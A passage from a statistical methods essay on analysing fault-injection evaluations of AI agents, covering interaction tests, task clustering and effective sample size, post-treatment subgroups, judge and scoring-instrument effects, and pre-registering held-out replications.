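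These calculations depend on the assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking it from outside evidence, since the study's own estimate may already be inflated. For most subgroup patterns in agents there is little outside evidence, so a range of values, as in the table, reflects the uncertainty better than a single value. According to *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Gelman later described the value of such calculations as rhetorical and said that he would not use the method in practice. That seems a fair limit on their use, since they show how selection affects estimates from small studies but can't recover the true interaction in a particular study.

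### Testing the difference itself

A subgroup pattern can also come from the wrong test. Researchers often test the fault's effect separately in each subgroup, find it significant in one and not in the other, and conclude that the subgroups differ. The invented example of 40 file tasks and 40 booking tasks shows why this doesn't follow. If b tasks out of n went from right to wrong under the fault and c went from wrong to right, the standard error of the effect is

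√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For file tasks, b is 12 and c is 2, so the effect is 25 points with a standard error of 8.5. For booking tasks, b is 7 and c is 3, so the effect is 10 points with a standard error of 7.7. The file effect is clearly significant at 2.9 standard errors from zero, while the booking effect, at 1.3, is not. But the interaction is 15 points with a standard error of √(8.5² + 7.7²) = 11.5, which also puts it only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so chance could easily account for it.

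Gelman and Stern (2006) state the general rule in their title, *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. The rule matters even when the p-values are not close to 0.05. For example, p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to estimates only 1.53 standard errors apart (*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, 2019). If the estimates come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is about 1.1 times its own standard error.

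The mistake is common even in leading journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, found 157 articles whose researchers had reason to compare two effects. The researchers tested the interaction in 78 of them, and in the other 79 they compared significance levels instead at least once. In about a third of the faulty cases, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the proper test would have been significant anyway, so the error leaves a claim unsupported but not necessarily false.

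Readers can often run the missing test themselves. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, explain how to do it from two published estimates and their 95% intervals. Divide the width of each interval by 3.92 to get its standard error, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. Then divide the difference between the estimates by the result to get z, which is significant if it is beyond 1.96 in either direction. (For ratios, such as relative risks, the calculation uses logarithms.)

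This test still needs to be run on Kraishan's model families. The gap in noticing between the reasoning model and its instruction-tuned counterpart was significant for Qwen, at −16.6 points (interval −27.2 to −6.2), but not for DeepSeek, at −4.0 points (interval −14.8 to +5.0).

The interval widths are 21.0 and 19.8 points, which give standard errors of 5.36 and 5.05. The gaps differ by 12.6 points, with a standard error of √(5.36² + 5.05²) = 7.36. So z is 1.71, p is about 0.09, and the 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 27.0 points. The data are compatible with no difference between the families and with a very large one. The table also includes the comparison with Claude and the same tests for whether the agent changed its next action after the fault.

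| Outcome | Families compared | Difference between the gaps | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Qwen and DeepSeek | 12.6 points | 7.4 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| Noticing | Qwen and Claude | 10.4 points | 6.0 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| Changing the next action | Qwen and DeepSeek | 9.1 points | 8.2 | 1.11 | 0.27 |
| Changing the next action | Qwen and Claude | 13.5 points | 4.9 | 2.77 | 0.006 |

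Qwen's reasoning model also changed its next action significantly more often than its counterpart, while the other two families showed no significant difference. In interaction tests, this gap differed significantly between Qwen and Claude but not between Qwen and DeepSeek. Even the Qwen–Claude result depends on how many comparisons the correction covers. Multiplying its p-value by three, for the three pairs of families on this outcome, gives 0.017, and multiplying by nine, to include noticing and recovery, gives 0.05. The Qwen–Claude difference is not yet a finding, but it would be a sensible hypothesis to test on a held-out sample.

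For noticing, the evidence for an effect common to all three model families is stronger than the evidence for a difference between them. The pooled gap is −9.3 points, with an interval from −14.3 to −5.3. To claim that Qwen is special, a researcher would need evidence of an interaction, meaning that the gap differs between families. Qwen's gap of 16.6 points is also probably an overestimate, since it drew attention because of its size.

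These tests are approximate because Altman and Bland's method requires independent estimates and every family ran the same 24 tasks. If the tasks that widened the gap for Qwen also tended to widen it for DeepSeek, the standard error of 7.36 is too large. A correlation of about 0.24 between the two gaps would raise z to 1.96. If the correlation is negative, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kraishan released the scored trials, so anyone could settle this by repeatedly resampling the 24 tasks and computing the difference between the families each time.

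## Why the sample is smaller than the number of runs

A researcher learns less from a thousand runs of 24 tasks than from single runs of a thousand different tasks. If one task makes a fault easy to notice, most runs of that task will end the same way, and the tenth run adds little information to the first nine. A researcher who counts every run as a separate observation gets confidence intervals that are too narrow, and may mistake the quirks of a few tasks for a difference between subgroups.

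Runs that share a task form a cluster. Clusters can also form in other ways, such as when researchers generate many prompts from one template. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

### Measuring the overlap between runs

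Suppose a study runs k tasks m times each. Outcomes vary partly because tasks differ from one another (call this variance B) and partly because runs of the same task differ (W). The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from the tasks:

ρ = B / (B + W)

It is 0 if the task makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way. The average over all the runs has variance

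B/k + W/(km)

because repeating a task averages out only the variation between its runs. If all the runs were independent, the variance would be (B + W)/(km). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, which often sample several people from the same neighbourhood. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

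In Kraishan's study, agents noticed a plausible wrong value in 58.8% of 374 runs. If those runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.588 × 0.412 / 374), or 2.55 points, and the 95% interval would extend 5 points either side. Kraishan resampled whole tasks and got an interval from 45.7% to 71.2%, which implies a standard error of 6.51 points. The design effect is therefore about (6.51 / 2.55)² = 6.5, so the 374 runs provide about as much information as 57 independent runs. With 24 tasks and nearly 16 runs per task, this implies a correlation of about 0.38 between runs of the same task.

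The design effect for timeouts is much smaller. The number of runs was almost the same, at 379, but the interval of 88.0% to 94.5% implies a design effect of only 1.35 and an effective sample of about 280. This is probably because an error message looks much the same in every task, while a wrong value can be obvious in one task, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, and hard to spot in another, such as a slightly altered share price. A researcher therefore can't calculate one design effect for a study and apply it to every fault and outcome.

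These correlations mix runs from six models. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation for single agents by running most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, it ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. They treat a high correlation as a good sign because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also makes repeated runs mostly redundant for estimating an average.

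GPT-5's 1,664 runs on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, for example, provide only about as much information as 41 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues report a suitably wide interval for its accuracy, from 28.1% to 60.4%. However, a standard-error formula elsewhere in their paper divides by the total number of runs as if they were independent. Applying it here would give a margin of ±2.4 percentage points instead of ±16.

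### Comparisons within tasks and between groups of tasks

How much clustering weakens a comparison depends on the kind of subgroup. A researcher can run the same task with different models and fault types. If two models run the same task and it makes faults easy to notice, it raises both models' detection rates, so its effect cancels in the difference between them.

Kraishan's comparison of reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts benefits from matching runs in 450 pairs by task, fault and repetition. The interval for the pooled gap in noticing extended about 4.5 points either side. It would have extended about 5 points if all 900 runs had been independent, so the comparison lost almost no precision by reusing the same 24 tasks.

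Comparing two faults on the same tasks has a further advantage. If both faults share the same clean runs, those runs drop out of the interaction:

(fault 1 − clean) − (fault 2 − clean) = fault 1 − fault 2

But pairing removes only the variation that the two sides share. Agents notice error messages in nearly every task and wrong values in some tasks much more than others, so the gap between loud and quiet faults varies by task. Kraishan reports a descriptive test that treats runs as independent and puts the 32.5-point gap 13.9 standard errors from zero. With the clustered intervals, and if a task's rates for the two kinds of fault are assumed to be unrelated, the gap is about 4.9 standard errors from zero, which is still far from zero. A 10-point gap with the same uncertainty would look decisive if the runs were treated as independent, but would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero after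 allowing for variation between tasks.

The relevant correlation for comparisons like these is between differences, not raw scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI editing of program files, calculates it as the share of the variance in paired differences that lies between tasks.

Domain and difficulty are properties of the task, so comparing domains or difficulty levels means comparing groups of tasks. Suppose a researcher splits Kraishan's 24 tasks into two groups of 12 and compares how often agents notice wrong values. Each group has a standard error of about 6.5 × √2 = 9.2 points, and the difference between the groups has a standard error of 13 points, so only a gap of more than about 25 points would be significant. In a test that treated the runs as independent, a 10-point gap would count as significant. If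 the two kinds of task did not really differ, that test would produce a false positive 44% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The table gives the false-positive rate for other design effects. These rates apply to tests that compare groups of clusters but treat the runs or questions as independent.

| Data | Observations in each cluster | Correlation | Design effect | False positives at the 5% level |
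|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, Kraishan | 16 runs of a task | 0.02 | 1.35 | 9% |
| Mild clustering | 10 runs on a fact | 0.08 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Wrong values, Kraishan | 16 runs of a task | 0.38 | 6.5 | 44% |
| Severe clustering | 45 questions from a rule | 0.90 | 40 | 76% |

The mild case is *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in a memory that an agent writes for itself, using 360 runs on 36 facts. The severe case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark whose questions come in large batches from the same rules. Its thousands of questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Large clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1, which produces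 a design effect of 3.4.

In a fault-injection study, subtracting each task's clean result removes differences in ordinary difficulty, but not differences in how much the fault harms each task. A researcher testing whether a fault hurts booking tasks more than file tasks therefore still has only as many independent examples of each type as there are tasks of that type.

### When there are only a few clusters

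Tasks can also resemble one another, which leaves even fewer independent units. Sachin Gupta found that advice made GPT-4o mini less successful in a study of 216 pairs of runs. Advice turned failure into success in 2 pairs and success into failure in 20. But the runs cover only nine tasks from three incident families.

Gupta tested this result with a sign-flip test. The test adds up the differences within each cluster and assumes that, if advice had no effect, each cluster's total would be equally likely to be positive or negative. It then counts how many of all the possible combinations of signs give an overall difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

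| Unit treated as independent | Number of units | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of runs (a different test, based on the 2 and 20 discordant pairs) | 216 | 0.00012 |
| Task | 9 | 8/512 = 0.0156 |
| Incident family | 3 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The last p-value could not have been lower. With k clusters there are 2^k combinations of signs. The most extreme result possible is for every cluster to point the same way, and only that combination and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

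2 / 2^k

The smallest two-sided p-value a sign-flip test can produce is 0.25 with three clusters, 0.063 with five and 0.031 with six, so the test needs at least six clusters to reach significance at the 5% level. It needs at least eleven to pass the first step of Holm's correction for 36 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0014.

A p-value of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that the families disagreed. Gupta also reports the result with each family left out, which implies that the effect of advice was −13.9 points in one family and −5.6 in each of the other two. A t-test on these three numbers gives a p-value of about 0.10. The t-test can go below 0.25 because it assumes that family effects follow a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check that. With either test, three families with effects in the same direction are weak evidence about the effect in a fourth.

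Clusters with no net difference don't count towards k, because flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. In another of Gupta's comparisons, a Qwen model did 12.8 points better in the advice condition. Five of the nine tasks showed no net difference, and the other four all favoured advice. Resampling the tasks gave an interval of 2.9 to 23.7 points, which excludes zero. But resampling these tasks could never produce a negative difference, and would produce zero only if all nine draws came from the five neutral tasks, a chance of (5/9)^9, or 0.5%. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.125, the minimum for four clusters.

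There is good reason to distrust this interval. None of the 205 saved runs shows the agent receiving the late advice, and the outcome was known for both runs in only 39 of the 108 planned pairs. Missing results and ordinary variation could have produced the whole difference. In another experiment, the net difference was zero on every task, including two where gains and losses cancelled out, so resampling gave an interval of zero width. Gupta describes such intervals as unstable and doesn't treat them as evidence about other tasks.

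### Runs in which the fault never fires

The number of useful runs also falls when a planned fault doesn't fire. In Kraishan's study, this removed 29% of the runs with a missing tool and 26% of those with a renamed parameter. Pairing increases the loss, since the fault has to fire in both runs. The main experiment planned 576 pairs of runs, one by a reasoning model and one by its counterpart, but at most 450 pairs entered the comparison.

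When a fault fails to fire in some runs, the effective sample size depends more on how those runs are spread across tasks than on how many there are. With 24 tasks, 16 runs per task and a within-task correlation of 0.38, the effective sample size is about 57. Losing 29% of the runs from every task reduces it only to about 55, because the lost runs largely duplicated the remaining runs of the same task. If the agent never calls the target tool in 7 of the 24 tasks, the study also loses 29% of its runs, but the effective sample size falls to 41. The overall firing rate is the same in both cases, so researchers should report how often each fault fired on each task.

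Losses can also distort comparisons between faults. If timeouts occur in every task but missing tools occur in only some, the differences between tasks no longer cancel completely. Restricting the analysis to tasks where the fault fires is harder than it sounds, because a fault may fire in one run of a task and not in another. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) makes this point about optional tools, which the same agent may call in one repetition and ignore in the next.

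Clustering raises the total number of runs needed even more when the relevant runs are rare. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* sought to compare a kind of run that made up 11.6% of the total and could not be assigned in advance. It calculated that the comparison needed 97 such runs per group if runs were independent and 164 after allowing for clustering. Getting 164 would take about 1,405 runs on 141 facts, but the study had only 36 facts.

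### What more runs can fix

Repeated runs reduce the noise from an agent behaving differently each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on a benchmark of software bugs, in which the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass chosen.

Gupta's repetitions show how such noise enters a comparison. When GPT-4o mini ran twice with the same advice on the same task under the same fault, the outcomes differed in 14 of 108 cases. Advice and the neutral message led to different outcomes at a slightly lower rate, in 22 of 216 pairs. These differences were more one-sided, with 20 of the 22 pairs favoring the neutral message, while the repetitions split 10 to 4. When few pairs differ, a lopsided split can easily arise by chance, and more repetitions make that less likely.

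However, repetition helps only up to a point, because a larger m reduces only the second term of the variance formula, B/k + W/(km). The effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, which is about 63 for Kraishan's wrong values. The study's 374 runs already gave an effective sample size of 57. The table shows what other designs would give with the same correlation of 0.38.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Effective sample size | 95% interval around 58.8% |
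|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 384 | 57 | ±12.7 points |
| 24 | 160 | 3,840 | 63 | ±12.2 points |
| 48 | 8 | 384 | 105 | ±9.4 points |
| 96 | 4 | 384 | 180 | ±7.2 points |
| 192 | 2 | 384 | 278 | ±5.8 points |

Running the same tasks ten times as often would narrow the interval by half a point. Spreading the original number of runs over 192 tasks would cut the interval's width by more than half. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly calculate that, for 400 runs, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. They assume a higher correlation than any they measured, but the reduction would still be 61% with their lowest measured value.

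Miller considers a test whose questions range evenly in difficulty from impossible to certain. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. He also advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, which removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer stays the same, but repetition can no longer reduce it. In practice, agents may still vary at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that scores at that setting had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points.

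More runs also can't fix an outcome measure that depends on how consistent the agent is. Kraishan's recovery measure, for example, is agreement with the end state of a clean run, and two clean runs agree 84.4% of the time for the Claude instruction-tuned model but 41.7% for three others. Suppose a fault ruins one run in five for every model, regardless of how the run would otherwise have ended. Agreement would fall by 16.9 points for the Claude model and 8.3 points for the three others. The fault would appear to hurt the more consistent model twice as much, and more runs would only make the estimate of this misleading gap more precise. Dividing each fall by the model's clean agreement rate removes the gap, giving 20% in both cases.

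Researchers also have to choose which uncertainty an interval should describe. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) treats its benchmark's tasks as fixed and calculates how much the score would change if the whole evaluation were repeated. That is a sensible way to judge whether a result would recur on the same tasks. A held-out sample contains different tasks, so an interval for predicting its result must include the variation between tasks.

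Kraishan's 288 unused tasks could supply much of that variation, though probably less than 288 independent tasks would, because they come from the same benchmark and use the same simulated environments. If tasks in the same environment behave alike, each environment is also a cluster, and there are only a few environments.

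## How the two samples can differ for reasons other than chance

A researcher who replaces the tasks often changes other things too, such as which runs fall into a subgroup or how those runs are scored. A subgroup pattern can then disappear even if the development sample was large and the pattern there was not due to chance.

### Subgroups that depend on what the agent did

Researchers know a task's domain before a run starts, but some subgroups only form during the run. In *SSCBench*, He and colleagues compared runs by when the agent saw evidence against an injected error. One fault replaced the option a customer had ordered with a different one, and the shop's product record could expose the mistake. Agents treated the false option as true in 15 of 25 runs (60%) where they saw the evidence before first using the option, and in 32 of 33 runs (97%) where the evidence came later.

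The agent's own path determines which group a run joins, so the apparent protection from early evidence may have another cause. When He and colleagues repeated runs with the same task, model and fault, 11 of 89 sets of repetitions included runs from more than one group. The mix of models also differed between groups. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 14 of the 40 runs with early evidence but only 4 of the 49 with late evidence (these counts include some control cases that the adoption figures leave out).

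Adoption rates can differ between early and late groups just because some agents contribute more runs to one group than the other. Suppose a careful agent adopts half of all faults and a hasty one adopts all of them, regardless of when they see the evidence. Both have the same number of runs. If the careful agent sees the evidence early in 80% of its runs and the hasty agent in 20%, adoption will be 60% in the early group and 90% in the late group. A held-out sample with only one of these agents would show no gap.

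The same action can also determine both an agent's group and its outcome. In 45 of the 47 runs that adopted the wrong option, the agent's first use of that option was already the mistake, so an agent that acted on it immediately both joined the late group and counted as adopting it. He et al. call the comparison descriptive rather than causal because they measured timing and adoption in the same runs.

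They also ran a check in which they altered the product record to agree with the false option, and adoption rose from 22 to 25 of 25 pairs. That 12-point rise suggests that contrary evidence reduces adoption, but by less than the 37-point gap between the groups would imply. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the check used only two models and didn't vary the timing.

The gap also depends on which cases the researchers include. Under a stricter rule about which faults were relevant to the task, agents adopted the false option in 6 of 13 runs with early evidence and 16 of 16 with late evidence. The gap grew from 37 to 54 percentage points, while the number of runs halved. If the stricter rule only removed cases, agents adopted the false option in 9 of the 12 removed runs with early evidence and 16 of the 17 with late evidence, a gap of 19 points. Two teams with slightly different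 inclusion rules could therefore find gaps of different sizes even if the agents behaved identically.

The same problem arises when researchers keep only the runs in which a fault took effect. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument of an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. This raised the error rate by 22.0 points across 1,085 pairs of runs. In the 376 pairs where the faulted run made at least one call and none failed validation, it rose by 44.7 points. But the clean runs in those pairs failed less often (26.3%, compared with 52.4% overall), so the subgroup has a larger share of easier tasks and more capable models. Gurram calls this result descriptive too.

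Sachin Gupta's study of recovery advice has a more extreme example. In 23 pairs of runs, only one run received a late message, either advice or a neutral one, and the two outcomes differed. In all 23, the run without the message succeeded and the run with it failed. The messages probably did not cause these failures, because the system sent them only to agents that tried to finish with steps missing.

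*Fully Latent Principal Stratification With Measurement Models* (2023) gives the general rule that effects within groups are not causally meaningful if the treatment may have influenced who belongs to each group. In a fault-injection study the fault is the treatment, so researchers can safely group runs by what happened before it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) makes the same point about judging a single step of an agent's run, where researchers can safely condition only on earlier steps.

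Another option is principal stratification, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) attributes to Frangakis and Rubin. It groups subjects by what they would do with and without the treatment. If a medical outcome exists only for patients who survive, for example, the meaningful comparison is among patients who would survive either way. Here, the corresponding group would be tasks on which the agent would consult the record in time with or without the fault. A single run can't identify those tasks, but researchers can estimate the agent's habits from repeated clean runs.

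To check whether a failed replication has this cause, researchers can compare subgroup sizes in the two samples and count how often repeated runs switch subgroup. They can then redo the comparison with groups based on clean runs. If the pattern disappears from the development sample too, the original grouping probably produced it.

### A different scoring instrument

Gurram scored the same 1,085 pairs in several ways, so the agents and tasks can't explain why the results differ.

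| Instrument | Error rate when clean | Error rate when faulted | Effect of the fault | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points | 18.4 to 25.5 |
| One language-model judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 points | 1.2 to 8.1 |
| Panel of three judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 points | −0.2 to 5.6 |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 points | −6.0 to −0.4 |

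The validator is an ordinary program that recomputes what the simulated tools should have returned. It checks which tools ran, their arguments, the state they left behind, and whether the values in the answer match the correct output. The other instruments compare the answer with a stored reference that describes the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the answer. A judge that sees only this reference can't tell whether the temperature is right. The panel marked about two thirds of answers wrong even without the fault, which left fewer answers that the fault could change from correct to incorrect. Text matching can accept an answer about the wrong city because it shares words with the reference.

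The validator has weaknesses too. Gurram developed it while looking at some of the same data, and it counts the planted argument as an error unless the agent repeats the call correctly. This rule doesn't explain much of the effect, though. Of the 157 pairs that went from right to wrong mainly because of it, 135 also had answers containing values that the correct tool output didn't support. Gurram also examined 18 disagreements between the validator and human annotators, who had seen only the references. The correct tool output supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none.

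Changing the instrument can remove a subgroup pattern as well as an average effect. The fault raised DeepSeek-V3's error rate by 32.6 points when measured with the validator but lowered it by 6.3 points when measured with the panel. A researcher who used the validator for the development sample and the panel for the held-out sample would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-V3's vulnerability had failed to replicate.

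Several claims from the first two versions of Gurram's paper did not hold up when the instrument changed. Gurram withdrew an estimate that errors propagate with a probability of about 0.62 and a claim that rejecting a bad input is unrelated to recovering from one. The scoring code had counted an error as spreading only if the text match also failed, so part of the result was true by construction. Gemini-2.0-Flash had also appeared to reject 95% of the injected errors, but it almost never ran a tool, so the injector had little to corrupt.

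Gurram also withdrew a claim that a monitoring program reduced hallucination in every model that called tools. The program had reduced wrong answers mostly by making agents decline to answer. By the validator's scoring, it made GPT-4o mini decline on 186 tasks, 100 of which the model had got wrong without the program. Declining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers.

Even a fairly accurate judge can change the size of an interaction. Suppose a judge fails a share *a* of good answers and passes a share *b* of bad ones. If these shares are the same in clean and faulted runs,

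measured effect = (1 − a − b) × true effect

If the judge fails 10% of good runs and passes 10% of bad ones, a true interaction of 15 points is measured as 12 points. With both error rates at 25%, it is measured as 7.5. If the error rates differ between the two kinds of run, the measured effect can change sign. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a change to a system raises its true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%, but the share of good outputs that the judge recognises falls by 3 percentage points. That fall lowers the measured pass rate by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The judge's other errors shrink the 2-point gain to 1.7, so the measured effect is 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points.

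The same judge could make errors at a different rate on the held-out sample if its tasks are easier or harder than the original ones. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judges wrongly accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Some of this difference comes from the mix of agents and benchmarks, and after adjusting for that, the trend was clear for only 4 of 15 evaluators.

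Replacing the judge can cause larger changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that switching the judge's model changed its leniency by up to 56.1 points, though accuracy rarely changed much. A newer judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successive upgrades and found a robust gain from only one.

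Two judges can produce nearly the same average score while disagreeing on many individual verdicts. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) replaced a GPT-4.1 judge with Gemini, the overall score moved by 0.18 points but 38.3% of the individual verdicts changed, 19.0 percentage points more than between two runs of the original judge. Subgroup differences are calculated from individual verdicts, so they can change a great deal even when the average barely moves.

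The most direct check is to rescore the development runs with the instrument used for the held-out sample. If the pattern disappears from the rescored runs, the new tasks aren't the reason it failed to replicate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first trying a new judge on a fixed set of examples. If all the scores shift together, recalibrating is enough, but if the examples change rank, the researchers need to rescore everything. A new judge that can't tell the examples apart is unusable. Rescoring requires full records, and Gurram had to leave the open-weight models out of the paired analysis because only their final answers had been kept.

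### A different mix of tasks or models

Suppose that in the invented example of file and booking tasks, the kind of task actually makes no difference, and the fault always adds 30 points on long tasks and 5 points on short ones. If 80% of the file tasks and 20% of the booking tasks are long, the effects come out the same as before:

file tasks: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points

booking tasks: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points

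The table shows what happens if the held-out sample has a different share of long tasks, with equal numbers of file and booking tasks throughout.

| Sample | Long file tasks | Long booking tasks | Effect on file tasks | Effect on booking tasks | Interaction | Effect over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 80% | 20% | 25 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Held-out, balanced | 50% | 50% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
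| Held-out, reversed | 40% | 80% | 15 | 25 | −10 | 20 |

The fault does the same harm to long and short tasks in every row, yet the interaction disappears in one held-out sample and reverses in the other. In the balanced sample, the overall effect doesn't change, so replicating the average would not reveal the problem.

Researchers can detect this by estimating the effect separately for long and short tasks in the held-out sample, then weighting the estimates by the development sample's shares. Here, reweighting would restore the 15-point interaction, but it would also show that length explains the pattern, which is a different claim from the one the researchers set out to test. The method requires both samples to contain long and short tasks of each kind, and it works only for features the researchers recorded.

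They can also split a change into a part due to the mix and a part due to changes within groups. In the example, the effect on file tasks falls by 7.5 points between the development sample and the balanced one, and the mix accounts for all of it. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark design, the share of benchmarks that use a language model for scoring rose by 7.96 points. Changes within groups account for 7.91 of those points, and a change in the mix of benchmarks accounts for only 0.05.

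The mix of models matters in the same way. Gurram's average effect of 22.0 points covers effects ranging from 0.6 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 36.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o mini, the average over the remaining five models would be 31.7 points. A second study could therefore report an effect about 44% larger just by leaving out those two models.

### A different interface

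Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o mini seemed hardly affected by the fault, but the interface may be the reason. Gurram's software did not show agents the format of each tool's arguments, and if a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the software ended the run without running the call. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, and GPT-4o mini ran none in 95. When Gurram showed GPT-4o mini the argument formats, its accuracy in clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Its apparent resistance to the fault might disappear if there were more working calls to corrupt, but Gurram doesn't report that test.

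In an experiment by He and colleagues, a tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it had not. The agent could discover this by rereading the reservation. The researchers deliberately removed an interface cue that encouraged it to do so.

| 115 matched runs | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the reservation again | 61 | 18 |
| Agent saw the evidence before relying on the false report | 54 | 0 |
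| Agent adopted the false report | 76 | 115 |

Removing the cue also removed a large difference between models. In the main experiment, which kept the cue, DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in one of 29. Without the cue, both models adopted it in every run. A held-out study could therefore find no difference between these models because of a small interface change, such as the absence of this cue.

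Less visible settings, such as the limit on a run's length, can also matter. Iannillo and colleagues limited agents to 40 rounds or turns in two of their frameworks and 25 steps in a third, and counted a run that hit the limit as a failure. These units aren't equivalent, but a fault that makes agents retry could look more harmful under a tighter limit.

If the interface has to change between samples, researchers can rerun some development tasks with the new interface. If the pattern disappears on those tasks, the cause is the interface change rather than a failure to generalise to new tasks. It also helps to compare how often agents call the target tool and how often they succeed in clean runs, since both can differ between samples even when no fault is injected.

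### A held-out test that cannot test the claim

Sometimes the pattern cannot appear in the held-out sample. Sachin Gupta compared several kinds of recovery advice on nine familiar tasks in which a server error blocked the agent's first three attempts to create or change anything. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 17 of 27 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. Gupta then wrote four new tasks in which the issue and the report depended on each other. In some, the report had to include the number of the issue the agent had just created.

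On the new tasks, each model succeeded in all 12 clean runs and none of the 12 faulted runs. The difference in recovery between Claude and Sol therefore fell from 63 points to zero. The new tasks also gave no way to compare the kinds of advice, because both runs in every faulted pair failed.

Gupta later found a flaw in the design. A safety rule allowed only three attempts at the same operation. On the familiar tasks, an agent could spread the three errors over two independent operations, such as creating the issue and writing the report. On the new tasks, it had to finish one operation before it could properly do the other, so all three errors fell on the same operation. The rule then blocked the fourth attempt, which was the first that could have worked.

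The rule doesn't explain all 24 failures, because both models gave up before it stopped them. Gupta repeated the experiment with four attempts allowed, and each model again failed all 12 of its faulted runs. Sol stopped after two errors in 11 runs and after three in the other, while Claude stopped after two errors in five runs and after three in seven. Gemini 4 Argon, which Gupta added to the repeat, also failed all 11 faulted runs with a known outcome, apparently because it ran out of time. In a small follow-up, it succeeded in one of two faulted runs with a 120-second limit and in neither of two with the usual 60-second limit.

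The attempt limit was therefore a flaw, but fixing it still left the claim untested on the held-out sample. When every run fails, a comparison can't distinguish advice that doesn't help from advice that would help on slightly easier tasks.

Gupta had checked the new tasks with eight scripted solutions, which all worked, but had run them without the fault. Running them with the fault would have exposed the attempt limit before any model was run on the tasks. It would not have revealed that the models stop trying early, because a script keeps trying for as long as it is programmed to. A few pilot runs with the models could have shown that, provided they used spare tasks of the same kind rather than the held-out ones.

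## Keeping the two studies separate and pre-registering the second

Pilot runs and spare tasks help only if the held-out tasks stay untouched until the end. The usual way to ensure this is to work in a fixed order:

1. Split the tasks into a development sample and a held-out sample before running any agent.
2. Develop the faults, the scoring and the hypothesis on the development sample alone.
3. Freeze the code, the task list and the model versions.
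4. Register the hypothesis and the analysis in a dated record.
5. Run the held-out sample once.
6. Report the two samples separately.

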